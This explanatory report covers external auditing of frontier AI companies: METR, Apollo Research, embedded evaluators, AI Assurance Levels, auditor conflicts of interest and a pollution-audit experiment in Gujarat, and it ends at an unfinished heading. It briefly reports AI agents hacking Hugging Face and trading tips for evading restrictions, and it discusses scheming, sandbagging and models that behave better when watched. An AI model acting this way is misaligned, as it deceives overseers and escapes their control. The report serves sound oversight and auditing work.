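# Independent auditing of frontier AI companies: conflicts of interest, limited capacity, and the work of METR and Apollo Research

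## What external auditors of frontier AI companies do, and who they are

In an external audit of an AI company, an outside organisation with access to non-public information checks the company's safety claims and practices. Frontier AI companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, build the most capable AI models, and much of what the public knows about the dangers of those models comes from the companies themselves. Since 2023 a small group of outside organisations has tested the models and, more recently, begun to examine how the companies handle them. The two best known are METR, an American nonprofit, and Apollo Research, a company with roots in London. Much of their work so far falls short of an audit, as METR has explicitly acknowledged.

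### Models, training and the risks in question

A frontier model is one at or near the limit of what AI can currently do. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts a general-purpose model or system as frontier AI if its performance on a broad set of tests is no more than a year behind the best. A model therefore drops out of the category as newer ones overtake it.

Developers train a model by adjusting the billions of numbers, called weights, that determine its behaviour. Training usually includes reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and the training software adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers save copies of the model during training, called checkpoints, and two checkpoints of the same model can behave quite differently.

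Many models write out intermediate reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer. Evaluators read it for clues to why a model did what it did. When a developer releases a model, it usually publishes a system card, which describes the model's behaviour, its risks and the tests that the developer and others ran. By then the company's staff may have been using the model for some time. This is called internal deployment, and it matters to auditors because a model can do damage before anyone outside the company knows it exists.

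Two dangers that come up constantly in this field are loss of control and scheming. In a loss of control, AI systems more capable than people would pursue goals that conflict with human interests, and people could no longer stop or correct them. Scheming is a narrower danger in which a model covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend, for instance by behaving well only while it is observed. Scheming is one way loss of control could happen, and it is hard to test for because the model tries to hide it.

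Brundage and colleagues list four categories of risk that an audit might cover: deliberate misuse, such as cyberattacks; unintended behaviour by the AI system; failures of information security, such as theft of a model; and social harms that emerge from wide use, such as addiction. METR and Apollo Research work mostly on unintended behaviour, so a company that has brought in both has still had little outside scrutiny of the other three.

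### Evaluation, review and audit

People in the field use "evaluation", "assessment" and "audit" loosely, and a reader who confuses them may conclude that an outside check established more than it did.

External auditors most often evaluate a single model by getting access to it, running tests and reporting what it did. METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 this way in 2025, and METR staff member Lucas Sato later described the public report as "not intended as a robust formal oversight artifact". Readers can learn a good deal about the model from such a report, but much less about the company, and the report may not cover every version of the model that the company runs. According to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), outsiders until recently often tested only the final checkpoint, shortly before the public release.

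In a document review, the company writes a risk report explaining how dangerous it thinks its models are and why it considers the risk acceptable, and the reviewer judges whether the evidence supports that conclusion. On 12 March, METR (2026) published a review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6. METR reviewed an unredacted version of the report, dated 11 February, and then a revised version that Anthropic provided on 3 March. Such a reviewer sees more than the public does, but the company has chosen the questions and assembled most of the evidence.

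Brundage and colleagues propose defining a frontier AI audit as having two parts, both based on "deep, secure access to non-public information". The first is verification, in which the auditor checks whether a particular claim is true, such as a claim about how much computing power went into training a model. The second is evaluation of the company's systems and practices against relevant standards, including its own safety policies, applicable regulations and industry best practice. For example, if a company states that it monitors everything its AI agents do on its internal network, the auditor would verify that the monitor covers every agent and evaluate whether the monitor is good enough.

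An audit therefore covers the whole company. Brundage and colleagues argue that risk comes from how software, computing hardware and company governance interact, so a sound test of one component can still lead to a wrong conclusion about the whole, a mistake they call an abstraction error. Even if a model passes every test on the day of its release, those tests would not reveal whether the company runs a less restricted version internally, stores the weights on a poorly defended server, or overrules its safety team to meet a product deadline.

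METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* is the closest thing it has published to a company-level check. METR used it to judge whether AI agents at the participating companies had the ability, the inclination and the chance to begin a "rogue deployment", in which agents operate by themselves and no human has approved it or knows about it. It drew on tests of models that the companies shared, information from the companies, and public sources. METR calls the exercise "entity-based rather than model-specific" and plans to repeat it periodically instead of tying it to product launches.

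The definition of an audit used here is a proposal, and some of its more than forty authors have a stake in it, since three work at METR and two at Apollo Research. In September 2026, Krywko reported in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that there was still no standard for what a rigorous audit of an AI company involves.

### METR

METR, pronounced "meter", stands for Model Evaluation and Threat Research. It began as ARC Evals, a project of the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. In December 2023 METR announced its new name and its separation from the center as an independent nonprofit. Most of its funding comes from donations. It takes no money from AI companies, though it accepts free use of their models. METR lists 27 technical and six operations staff, besides its leadership and policy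 staff. That is a small team for an organisation that has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon.

METR specializes in AI agents, which are models that act through software tools over many steps instead of only answering questions. It first concentrated on what agents can do, from suggesting a small change in a program to carrying out AI research alone. Its best-known measure is the time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. More recently, METR has also studied whether agents might take actions that no human intended, and whether anyone would notice and contain them. It has tried to get past the systems Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their internal agents. By November 2026, the projects on its home page included an investigation of a hacking incident at OpenAI and an assessment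 of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic.

### Apollo Research

Apollo Research started on 29 May 2023 and has studied scheming from the beginning. In its first year, according to Apollo Research (2024), it built a demonstration for the UK's AI Safety Summit in which a language model under pressure strategically deceived its user. In 2024 it tested OpenAI's o1 model before release and published what it calls the first evidence that frontier models can scheme "in context", meaning in response to the goals and circumstances that a prompt sets up. In 2025 it ran evaluations for all the major developers and worked with OpenAI to study training methods meant to prevent scheming.

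Apollo Research at first operated under a fiscal sponsor, an existing charity that houses a project and handles its money. On 20 January 2026 it announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a public purpose written into its charter (Apollo Research, 2026). It said it was making the change because demand for its research and evaluations was growing and would be hard to meet at scale as a nonprofit. The new company has outside investors and a separate team that builds monitoring tools for AI agents, so it now sells products in the field in which it evaluates others.

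METR initially wanted above all to develop the science of evaluation and was content for governments or other groups to do the auditing, whereas Apollo Research meant to be an auditor itself. Apollo Research's *Theories of Change for AI Auditing*, an early statement of its plans, describes five kinds of audit: of AI systems, training design, deployment, security and governance. Apollo Research did not expect one organisation to do all five. It suggested, for example, that cybersecurity firms or even intelligence agencies might be best placed to audit security. It also warned that audits could create false confidence, and that auditors' recommendations would need regulators' backing to make anyone safer.

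### Other evaluators

Several other organisations do related work, and their specialities differ enough that a company may need more than one of them.

- Transluce is a nonprofit AI lab, under the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt, that builds tools for understanding how models behave and investigates incidents.
- SecureBio is a nonprofit that specialises in biological risks, such as the help a model might give to someone trying to make a pathogen.
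- Goodfire is a company that works on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network as it produces an answer.
- Accenture is a large consulting firm, and the only one of the five whose main business lies outside AI safety and security research.
- The UK AI Security Institute is a government body. It and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, have tested models before release and found safety problems that the developers then fixed, as Brundage and colleagues note.

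### From informal pilots to embedded evaluators

The first checks of this kind took place in the first half of 2023, when ARC Evals (later renamed METR) had early access to OpenAI's GPT-4 and a version of Anthropic's Claude. Outsiders came to see METR as an auditor because of these checks. By the end of May 2024, METR had published a correction, *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, in which it wrote, "We should not be considered to have 'audited' GPT-4 or Claude."

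METR called the projects informal pilots or research collaborations because it had worked under non-disclosure agreements, with neither a right nor a duty to tell anyone outside the companies what it found. Also, nobody had formally expected its findings to influence the decision to release a model, and it had lacked the access that a proper evaluation requires. OpenAI's system card for GPT-4 confirms that the evaluators had several early versions of the model but not the final one, which was better at solving some problems and could handle longer texts. They also could not fine-tune the model, that is, train it further on particular tasks to see what it could then do. OpenAI wrote that a reliable judgement would need both the final version and fine-tuning.

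The idea of putting evaluators inside AI companies gained wide public attention in September 2026. In July, OpenAI had disclosed that its agents had hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Researchers later found that OpenAI had kept quiet about an earlier episode, in which agents made more than 15,000 edits to a German programming wiki and used it to swap tips for evading restrictions. In the second week of September, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned publicly and accused the two companies of gambling with people's lives. *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026) recounts these events as the background to Anthropic's decision.

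On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive called for AI companies to slow the rate at which they make models more capable. The first step of the plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) is for every frontier company to give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access like that of its own employees. Without such a team, according to Amodei, nobody could verify that a company was keeping a promise to slow down. Amodei compared this to banking, where supervisors sometimes work inside the banks they oversee, and committed Anthropic to the step immediately, whatever other companies did. The second and third steps are coordination among democratic countries and then with authoritarian ones.

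An evaluator who works in this way is called an embedded evaluator. Amodei gave the role three jobs: verifying that the company follows its safety practices and commitments, reporting incidents, and helping assess whether models and their training processes are aligned with what their developers intend. The pledge also let the evaluators publish their findings without Anthropic's editorial control, although the company could still redact some kinds of sensitive information. This largely addresses METR's complaints about secrecy and access in 2023. It does less to link evaluations to decisions, because the evaluators' jobs do not include stopping a release.

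Other company heads responded within hours. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns the AI developer SpaceXAI, wrote that "Dario is right", that Sam Altman of OpenAI then agreed on the need to "pace the frontier", and that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said that evening that the direction was correct but the details needed work. These statements endorsed slower development in general. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (ABC News, 2026) reported on 16 September that Altman also called Amodei's proposal for evaluators a "great idea" and said that OpenAI would do the same.

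Apollo Research argued on 29 September that tests of a final checkpoint could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the behaviour arose much earlier in development. Apollo Research had an interest in this conclusion, since it was already preparing to become an embedded evaluator. The point about timing holds regardless, because a test just before release comes too late for harm that a model does during training or internal deployment.

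The first placements followed in the autumn. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had begun receiving employee-like access. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators, and was in early talks with Hugging Face, the target of the July hack. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as participants. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week stay. Two days after OpenAI's announcement, NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that the programme looked much more restrictive than the "employee level" access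 Altman had promised.

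## What an outside check adds, and how much assurance to ask for

The case for bringing in outsiders rests on four premises, each true up to a point: a company knows more about its models than anyone else, it gains from favourable findings, much of the evidence has to stay confidential, and outsiders bring methods the company lacks.

### Testing the premises

Outsiders most lack knowledge of how a company uses and governs its models internally. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published in September 2026 by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, points out that the risks depend on this. Brundage and colleagues expect the gap to grow because companies withhold details that could help attackers and may keep dangerous systems in-house, and because more capable models may deliberately underperform in tests. Anthropic says it wants evaluators to understand its systems as well as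 the company does.

Even an auditor who knew everything the company knows might be unable to say whether a model is safe, because the company is often unsure too. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Much of the confidential evidence had several plausible readings, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic remained significantly uncertain about it. *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), a research digest, quotes a similar admission about Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic screens training environments for problems, but it had "not quantified the effectiveness" of the screening and had trained on some bad environments before catching them.

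The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) observes that safety claims still rely entirely on evaluations by the companies themselves or by vendors they select. Brundage and colleagues describe pressure on internal safety teams to narrow their scope or sign off early so a product ships on time. Apollo Research adds that, even in a well-meaning company, internal auditors may go easy on colleagues to avoid seeming to slow them down.

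Companies also have good reasons to find faults, since a model that fails in front of customers costs them money. In a July 2026 essay that *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* summarises, Apollo Research concedes that a developer's own engineers are best placed to find the failures they already care about. Outsiders are needed for the cases a developer has least reason to examine, such as a model that schemes during training but behaves well by the end. Apollo Research wants to do this work itself, but the distinction can help anyone decide how to spend an audit budget.

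Outsiders sometimes reach a less favorable conclusion than the company does. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. This is a single case, and the evidence is so ambiguous that the difference need not come from bias. An outsider the company chose may also have conflicts of interest.

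Anthropic gives two reasons for not publishing everything: some information could help malicious actors, and some is commercially sensitive, such as details of computing power and training. Keeping information from malicious actors protects everyone, while commercial secrecy mainly protects the company, although it may also slow a race by keeping methods from competitors. In the October assessment, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it aimed to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers". When the public can't see such evidence, someone independent has to check it, and the public has to trust that person's account.

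The last premise, about methods, depends on what the outsider does. An outside evaluator can compare several companies' models, whereas competition and antitrust concerns usually confine an internal team to its own. Outsiders may also see different behaviour. Krywko reports that researchers at Transluce varied whom a model believed it was talking to while keeping the tasks the same. When it believed it was talking to employees of AI labs, its answers tended to be more cautious and its reasoning longer and more critical. The effects were small on average, but they suggest that a company's staff could see slightly better behaviour than its customers do. An evaluator who discloses their role might have the same problem.

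Some outside checks involve no new tests. For their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the company's internal report, and they called their review "relatively lightweight". Reviewers who work this way can find flaws in the company's argument, but they cannot discover a behaviour that the company's tests missed.

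### Confirmation, robustness and supplementation

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose member firms develop frontier models. Its *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) distinguishes three functions that outsiders can serve.

Confirmation means checking the company's own evaluations. Outside assessors may rerun tests, ask whether the tests measure the right thing, or examine whether the results support the safety conclusion. If a company reports that a model falls just short of a dangerous threshold for autonomous AI research, an assessor might rerun the tests behind that finding. An assessor might also ask whether a "capture the flag" exercise, in which a model hunts for hidden text on a computer system, measures real hacking ability or only skill at puzzles.

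Rerunning a test often turns up mistakes in the original testing, or scores that shift when someone slightly rewords the prompt. It requires a nearly identical version of the model, the exact prompts and the scoring rules, which are hard to get. Even then, results can differ because models do not give the same answer every time. Reviewing a test's design takes less work but will not reveal a bug that appears only when the test runs.

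In robustness work, the assessor tests the company's safety claims using different methods of its own choosing. This includes adversarial testing, in which the assessor tries to get around a model's safeguards as an attacker would. METR's evaluation of GPT-5 is robustness work, while its reviews of Anthropic's risk reports are confirmation.

Supplementation means lending the company expertise or staff that it lacks, for instance to design a test in a specialised field. This can make a model safer, but it has less to do with evaluating the company's claims. When a company announces that "external experts" tested its model, a reader should find out whether those experts checked its conclusions or only supplied extra expertise or staff.

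The Frontier Model Forum suggests that targeted confirmation may be enough for models far from a dangerous threshold, and that models near or past one might also benefit from robustness work. The weakness in this advice is that the developer's own tests usually determine how close a model is to a threshold, so a faulty internal test could also lead people to skip the outside check that would have exposed the fault.

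### The AI Assurance Levels

Two auditors can do the same kind of work and deserve very different amounts of trust, so Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). Each level describes how confident an auditor can be in a conclusion, whether or not it is favourable. For example, an auditor could find with high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor.

The levels differ partly in access. With black-box access, an auditor sees only a model's inputs and outputs. Grey-box access adds some of the internals, and white-box access covers everything, including the weights. The table summarizes the scheme. Brundage and colleagues call their cost estimates loose and very uncertain.

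| Level | What the auditor sees | What the auditor takes on trust | A conclusion the audit could support | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Black-box access to several versions of one system, with its chain of thought and with safety filters on or off; a few internal documents; some interviews. Weeks to a few months. | Most of what the company says | In three weeks of testing, no evidence that the system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks | $300,000–600,000 |
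| AAL-2, moderate | Grey-box access to key systems; samples of logs; records of computing power; the company's full safety argument; interviews across departments. Months at least. | That the samples are typical and the company is not actively deceiving the auditor | The company's capability tests gave the same results when rerun, and it followed its release procedure | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | White-box access to all models; training data; internal messages about safety; continuous monitoring; authority to examine anything. Several years. | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | No undisclosed training run above an agreed size | Several million dollars a year |
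| AAL-4, very high | Tamper-evident records across the company's infrastructure; checks on the hardware itself; unannounced inspections by several teams. Continuous. | That nobody has an evasion technique unknown to the system's designers | The company kept to agreed limits on training, even allowing for attempts to cheat | Several million dollars a year |

The biggest step on the scale is from AAL-2 to AAL-3, where auditors begin to look seriously for deception as well as error. At AAL-2, an auditor can catch sloppiness, cherry-picked results and gaps between written policy and practice, but a company that secretly trained another model would probably not be caught. Even AAL-3 would not satisfy someone who believed the company would exploit every chance to cheat. Brundage and colleagues drew on arms control verification for AAL-4, which they suggest may eventually be needed to check an agreement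 between the United States and China.

In January 2026 they judged that the best current audits reached AAL-1, and counted METR's review of an earlier Anthropic report on sabotage risk among the first to do so. They recommended AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. A company could count as leading if, in the past year, it produced a system within three months of the state of the art.

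They expected AAL-2 to be feasible by mid-2026, and the embedded placements of that autumn meet some of its requirements, such as access to staff and internal documents. But AAL-2 also requires auditors to confirm that the models they test are the ones the company deploys, and to review company practices broadly. An embedded placement does not guarantee either. Other work remains well below AAL-2. For example, the October review by Jurkovic and colleagues involved no model testing and had less access than even AAL-1 describes.

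Brundage and colleagues judged in January that AAL-3 was at least very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible. They thought heavy investment might make AAL-3 possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027. The obstacles are both technical and institutional. To detect a hidden training run, an auditor has to account for a company's computing power, and nobody yet does this well. Auditors would also need training records that the company cannot forge and secure ways to examine its most valuable secrets. AAL-3 also requires several accredited auditors, funding from someone other than the audited company, and an oversight body that can inspect the auditors' work. In January, Brundage and colleagues were still urging others to set up the accreditation scheme and the oversight body.

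OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* explains that secure testing is difficult because either the company hands its model to the evaluator, or the evaluator hands its test questions to the company, which could then train on them. A pilot in August 2026 made progress on this problem. AVERI, an auditing institute that Brundage runs, tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite inside a secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer that keeps each party's data from the other. According to Google DeepMind (2026), the evaluator could not see the model's weights and Google could not see the questions.

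*Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* describes the pilot's limits. AVERI could not inspect all of Google's code, and Google's own services verified the enclave, so a sceptic would still have to trust Google. The model was also small enough to run on a single chip. Encryption added less than 5% to the computing load, and most of the expense came from legal agreements and code review. This method can keep a test secret from the company, but it does not help auditors find models the company never mentioned.

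### What a clean report is worth

How much assurance to pay for depends on how bad it would be to rely on a false claim and how likely the auditor is to catch one. An example with invented numbers shows how much the auditor's chance of catching a false claim matters. Suppose a company claims to monitor every AI agent on its network, and before any audit there is a 20% chance that the claim is false. Suppose also that the auditor clears true claims 95% of the time.

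Imagine 1,000 claims like this one, of which 200 are false and 800 true. The auditor clears 760 of the true ones. If the auditor catches 70% of the false claims, 60 slip through, so 60 of the 820 clean reports are wrong, or about 7%. If the auditor catches only 20%, then 160 slip through and 160 of 920 clean reports are wrong, or about 17%. As a formula, where *f* is the prior chance that a claim is false, *c* the share of false claims that the auditor catches and *s* the share of true claims that the auditor clears:

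chance that a cleared claim is false = *f*(1 − *c*) / [*f*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *f*)*s*]

A clean report from the weak auditor hardly changes the chance that a claim is false, which was 20% to begin with. An objection from the same auditor raises it to 50%, because the auditor objects to 40 false claims and 40 true ones. An objection from the strong auditor raises it to 78%.

The AAL scale is qualitative, so it doesn't give a catch rate to put into the formula. The rate will also depend on why a claim is false. An auditor at AAL-1 might catch many honest mistakes but almost no deliberate concealment, in which case a clean report would be weak evidence for a reader who suspects concealment.

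### False confidence and safety-washing

Apollo Research has warned that audits could do more harm than good if they create false confidence. People may misjudge how much assurance a test provides, or a company may use an audit to look safer than it is, a practice known as safety-washing. In the illustration, someone who mistakes the weak auditor for the strong one believes the risk is 7% when it is 17%.

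Apollo Research also worries that companies will neglect their own safety work because they expect auditors to catch the problems. If such neglect raised the initial chance of a false claim from 20% to 25%, a clean report from the weak auditor would lower it only to about 22%, which is still higher than the 20% with no audit and no neglect. A clean report from the strong auditor would lower it to just under 10%.

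The worry also has technical grounds. Tests of behaviour can show that a model has a dangerous capability, but they cannot prove that it lacks one. In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) list assumptions that evaluators rely on: that they have thought of all the important threats, that their test tasks are good stand-ins for the real danger, and that they got the model to show its full ability. They argue that many of these assumptions cannot currently be justified well. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), in its early post *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, considered the science too new for anyone to certify a system as safe. The situation has not obviously improved since. In October 2026, AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* warned that AI progress had outpaced several practices for managing risk.

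Apollo Research replies that careful communication, better methods and the licensing of auditors can keep the danger small. It stresses in a separate policy statement that evaluations alone cannot assure safety and should be one of several layers of defence. This is sensible, but it depends on auditors writing carefully and everyone else reading carefully. Barnett and Thiergart would put the burden on developers, through regulation that makes them state and justify the assumptions behind their evaluations, and halt development if the justification is inadequate or the tests show unacceptable danger.

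The AALs help a little, because they show what the auditor took on trust. Brundage and colleagues also want findings to lapse automatically when their assumptions stop holding, since a change to a system can make a conclusion misleading within days or weeks. These limits are a good argument against treating a clean report as a safety certificate. Provided that companies keep up their own work, they are a weaker argument against having audits, since even the weak auditor in the illustration catches 40 false claims in every 1,000.

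### Whether there is anything definite to verify

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face hack, says that verifying claims and auditing compliance are valuable, but thinks the enthusiasm for them in September 2026 was premature. An auditor can only verify a claim that is precise enough to be wrong, and Cotra finds companies' claims about loss of control far too high-level for that. Cotra also says that no company's public claims cover all the important questions.

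Researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful AI system would try to undermine human control. Companies report results on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training simply taught the models to do well on those tests. Cotra concludes that outsiders should first produce evidence by forming hypotheses about the risk and looking for creative ways to test them, and should publish as much of it as they can. Shared standards would come later, once people understood the current risk and how well companies' precautions work.

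METR's November review of the risk report lends this some support. METR had extensive confidential data and a specific question, whether certain models had crossed an early warning threshold, but it could conclude only that it was plausible they had. Either the threshold or the evidence was too imprecise for a definite answer.

Others would still start from claims. Five days after Cotra's essay, Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposed that evaluators assess the risk of scheming by verifying or falsifying developers' safety claims. OpenAI likewise considers an evaluation report most useful when it specifies which claim the test setup could support. An auditor who insists on a definite claim may get the company to produce one. Apollo Research's July essay gives the example of a claim that no checkpoint during training gamed the process in pursuit of a badly misaligned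 goal. One counterexample would refute this claim, but to confirm it the auditor would need a reliable way to recognise such gaming, which Cotra says is missing.

An audit that starts from the company's claims leaves out whatever the company chose not to claim. An open investigation can examine things the company would rather it didn't, but it may end without a clear verdict that a regulator could act on.

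Someone commissioning an audit can use both by sorting the questions first. Some questions have definite answers that an auditor can try to verify now, such as whether a company followed its release procedure or how much computing power it used to train a model. An open investigation is more useful for questions that can't yet be settled this way, such as whether a model would resist human control. A higher AAL would not help much with these, since auditors would have deeper access but still no known way to test the claim.

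## Choosing an auditor: money, personal ties and other conflicts of interest

Whoever commissions an audit needs someone who understands frontier AI and has little to gain from any particular result. Few people meet both conditions, because most of those with the right skills have worked for an AI company, have friends at one, or need one to cooperate on their next project.

A conflict of interest is any circumstance that gives an auditor a reason to prefer one finding to another. It doesn't prove that the auditor is biased, but readers usually can't tell whether it affected a report, so they have to judge the auditor partly by its circumstances.

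Lying is probably a smaller problem than leniency. An auditor can go easy on a company by narrowing the question, ending a test early, or accepting an explanation that needed another week of investigation, all without putting a false statement in the report that someone could find.

### How each kind of conflict could bend a finding

An auditor that relies on a client's fees has a reason to keep that client, even if the fee is fixed in advance and does not depend on the findings. Suppose an auditor makes a profit of $1 million a year on a contract it expects to keep for five years, and a harsh report would raise the chance of losing the contract by 20 percentage points. The harsh report would then cost the auditor an average of $1 million in lost profit.

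Credit ratings offer some evidence of this. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites a comparison by Strobl and Xia of two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by those companies and the other by investors. The two agencies' ratings differed more when the company-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake.

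Free use of models can work like a fee. AI companies sell use of their models by the token, a small chunk of text, and they give some evaluators large numbers of tokens. METR's founder, Elizabeth Barnes, writes that several companies also provide free access for research outside evaluations. An evaluator that annoys such a company could lose the access it needs for its other work as well.

Donors can have a stake too. If a donor's fortune consists of AI shares, a damaging report could shrink it, and an evaluator might soften the report without being asked. The Next Web's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI's rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* describes the funding of Redwood Research, which helped METR investigate the Hugging Face hack. The grant came from Coefficient Giving, a foundation whose money is overwhelmingly from an early Facebook fortune. Coefficient's chief executive expects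 AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI list on the stock market. Only some of that would go to AI safety, but a crash in AI shares could also reduce the budget for scrutiny just when companies were tempted to skimp on safety.

*EA as a Moloch nobody chose* extends this worry to the case where an AI company's employees become the main funders of the organisations meant to oversee it. The essay appeared on the forum of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* reports that would-be buyers were struggling to find Anthropic employees willing to sell their shares. Until employees sell, the amount they can give rises and falls with the company's value.

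Donors and products can also give an auditor a reason to overstate risks. People who give money because they fear AI may be more willing to fund an evaluator that finds danger. A firm that sells monitoring software benefits when its reports conclude that AI agents need more monitoring. But if the audited company buys that software, the firm also has a reason to be lenient. Whoever commissions an audit therefore has to ask whether each conflict encourages the auditor to overstate risks or understate them.

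When staff move between companies and auditors, they bring knowledge that is hard to get any other way. They may also feel loyalty or resentment toward their former employer, or own shares in it. A job offer from the company during an audit is worse, because the auditor may soon report to the people being audited. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Joe Bak-Coleman (2026) reports that one evaluator on METR's November assessment of Anthropic was in talks with Anthropic about a job.

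Friendships with a company's staff make it awkward for an auditor to press for an answer or to write that someone's work was poor. An auditor married to an employee also shares a household income with them. Auditors who share an office with the company's staff hear useful gossip about the company, but they also have lunch with the people they may have to criticise.

The last conflict can grow during the audit. Duflo and colleagues cite work by the psychologist Max Bazerman and others suggesting that auditors find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests. An embedded evaluator sits among the company's staff for weeks or months and sees how hard they work and how reasonable their compromises look from inside. Replacing the team regularly would limit this, but each new team would have to learn how the company works.

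### The experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best experimental evidence on whether better incentives produce more honest audits comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there with a high potential to pollute must submit a yearly environmental audit. Each factory hires and pays its own auditor, who visits for about a day in each of three seasons, measures the pollution and sends a report to the factory and the state regulator.

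On paper, the system already had strict safeguards. Audit teams had to be recertified every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor who filed inaccurate reports could lose certification. Even so, regulators, auditors and plants all told Duflo and colleagues that the audits were unreliable. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees per audit on average, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant, cost roughly 40,000, so some auditors were presumably skipping measurements.

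The researchers took all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions and put 233 of them, chosen at random, under a reformed system for two years. The other 240 continued as before. The reform had four parts:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to re-measure a random 20% of the auditors' readings, typically about ten days after the audit.
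- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the re-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also re-measured pollution at a sample of plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. They found that 29% of the auditors' readings at these plants falsely showed pollution within the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they probably attracted less attention than very low readings would have.

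Under the reformed system, auditors were 23 percentage points less likely to report a false pass, a fall of about 80%. Auditors under the old system also reported pollution too low, by an average of 0.30 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary). The reform raised reported readings by 0.15 to 0.21 standard deviations, closing at least half of that gap.

The plants then cut their actual pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with most of the reduction at the plants with the highest readings. Those plants faced the greatest risk from accurate reports, because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for them.

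The same audit firms reported more truthfully when the plant no longer chose and paid them, so the improvement was not simply due to the reform attracting more honest auditors. In the second year, 15 of the 34 firms worked under both systems at once, and the improvement held when Duflo and colleagues compared each firm's reports under the two systems.

The experiment tested the four parts as a package, so it can't show how much each contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on one another. If plants still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency stays valuable to an auditor despite re-checks. Random assignment helps little if the fee is too small to pay for the measurements, and a plant can undo the effect of higher pay with a bribe if nobody re-checks the readings.

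### What carries over to AI companies

Duflo and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to other industries. But the arrangement they studied resembles the one in AI, where a company usually chooses its evaluator, sometimes pays it, and decides whether to invite it back. Gujarat's auditors were certified, faced limits on repeat business and severe penalties, and still filed false reports. A code of conduct for AI auditors could fail in the same way if the companies still do the hiring.

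Purely random assignment would work badly for AI auditing. Gujarat's auditors all measured the same pollutants, but AI evaluators have different specialties, and it would be a waste to send experts in biological weapons to look for scheming. An outside body could instead choose from a shortlist of qualified evaluators. This would still prevent the company from picking the evaluator it expected to be most lenient.

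Re-checks would work for questions with definite answers. A second evaluator could rerun a random sample of capability tests, or read the same logs to see whether a company followed its release procedure. Re-checks would work less well for questions like whether a model would resist human control, because nobody can measure that directly, as a meter measures pollution. Two honest evaluators might disagree, and paying them to agree would encourage them to copy each other.

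The Gujarat experiment provides little evidence about how friendship or sympathy affects auditors, because its auditors spent only about three days a year at a plant, while an embedded evaluator may spend months inside a company. Central payment would not stop that evaluator from liking the staff or hoping for a job there. The drop in pollution also depended on a regulator that acted on bad readings. If an AI company faces no penalty for bad findings, honest auditing may make the reports more accurate without improving the company's conduct.

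### Ways to pay an auditor

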